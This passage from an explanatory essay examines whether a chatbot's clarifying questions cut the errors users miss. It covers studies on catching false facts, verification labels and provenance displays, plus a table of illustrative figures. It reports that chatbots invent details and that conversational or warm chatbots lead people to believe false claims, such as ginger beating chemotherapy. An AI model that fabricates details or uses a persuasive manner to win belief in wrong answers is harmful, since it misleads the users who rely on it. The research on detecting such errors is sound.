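Zheng and colleagues also considered using false facts. In a pilot, 21 people each saw one correct reply, one that broke a requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. The researchers dropped factual errors because so few people found them that any effect of the questions would have been hard to detect.

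If people rarely catch false facts anyway, asking them questions first can't make them catch many fewer. The number they miss then depends almost entirely on how many the model generates, which favours asking first whenever it reduces that number. But participants in the pilot had to consult a source to find the factual error, whereas Joan Pettifer would recognise a false claim about her own university without looking anything up. Because she is much more likely to catch such an error to begin with, her chance of catching it could drop more if the questions made her read less carefully.

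The results suggest that users should be most careful with details next to their own answers. If a user tells the model that she studied at Cardiff and it writes that she graduated from Cardiff with first-class honours, she might miss the invented detail because part of the sentence is familiar, though nobody has tested this directly.

Two other experiments tested how people respond to wrong answers, but they varied the chatbot's manner, not whether it asked clarifying questions. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people false health information from a chatbot. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even the claim that ginger could treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants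 agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more than with a neutral one's, although they had tools for checking facts. Asking clarifying questions may make a chatbot seem more conversational, but neither experiment shows that it would make people more likely to believe wrong answers.

### Fewer errors and less checking

Whether asking first leaves more or fewer errors uncaught depends on both effects:

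uncaught false claims = F(1 − q)

As before, F is the number of false claims in the text and q is the share of them the user notices. The table takes F from the earlier examples of Pettifer's biography and the history essay. The values of q are invented for illustration, and in both examples q is lower after the user answers questions.

| Text | False claims (F) | Share noticed (q) | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
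| Biography from a bare prompt | 3.6 | 70% | 1.08 |
| Biography after five answers | 1.35 | 50% | 0.68 |
| History essay without questions | 4.0 | 30% | 2.80 |
| History essay after one useful answer | 3.85 | 20% | 3.08 |

Pettifer has fewer uncaught errors even though she checks less well, because her answers to the model's questions prevented so many false claims. Asking first would leave her worse off only if she noticed fewer than 20% of the errors. The essay has more uncaught errors when the model asks a question first, because one answer prevents too few errors to make up for even a modest loss of attention.

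If people miss 39% of errors without questions and 52% with them, as in the smart-lock experiment, asking must remove at least a quarter of the errors to leave fewer uncaught. The reduction is more than 60% for the biography but under 4% for the essay. The threshold of a quarter is a rough estimate and probably too high, because some participants rejected faulty replies only as a matter of preference. If an error counts as caught only when the participant named it, the threshold is about 11%. Either threshold could be quite wrong for false facts, which the main experiment did not include.

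### Helping users check

A general warning that the model can make mistakes is easy to add but probably does little to stop users from acting on its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of whether people act on AI errors and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested it.

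In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. A biography has no published source for most of its claims, but the user's answers can serve as sources instead. Software could link each statement about Pettifer to the answer it came from and highlight any statement without one. It would then highlight "numerous awards" in John's biography and the first-class honours in hers.

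*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) proposes an Assumption Ledger, which lists the claims a conversation relies on and separates what the user has committed to from what the model has inferred. Users can inspect where each claim came from and endorse or dispute the claim. The ledger is a design proposal, so the paper provides no evidence that it would help people catch more errors.

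Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a related display by having 81 people judge true and fabricated summaries. Without any labels, people rated the fabricated summaries about as highly as the true ones. When a display showed how much of each text had verified support, they rated the true summaries 4.15 points higher. The researchers had set the display to be right every time, so this result shows how much accurate labels could help. The automatic score meant to produce the display was barely better than chance at detecting hallucinations (0.535 on a scale where chance is 0.5). Matching a biography against a short list of the user's answers should be easier than verifying claims on the open web, though the program would still make some mistakes.

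People may also ignore good labels. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that marked unsupported claims in AI-generated answers about scientific papers. The researchers trusted the model less than when they had ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when editing it. Checking took effort, and they were short of time. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, nearly half the people offered an option to verify the chatbot's claims clicked it, and trust fell only among them. Some of them may have been more sceptical to begin with.

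Labels could make the problem worse. Zheng and colleagues warn that marking a whole topic as covered may strengthen the impression that it needs no more attention. The label "you chose to fit the lock yourself" would be accurate, but it might draw attention away from the late bracket in the same paragraph. Labels should therefore apply to single statements and should not imply that a statement is true just because the user supplied it.

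Zheng and colleagues also suggest having the system check more thoroughly the parts of its reply that rely on the user's answers, since users may check those parts least. After the reply, they suggest, the system could ask a further question, such as whether the proposed schedule meets the deadline. For Pettifer's biography, the model could list the statements that did not come from her and ask her to confirm or delete each one. That would take her more time, but she would have to look at the invented honours before using the text.
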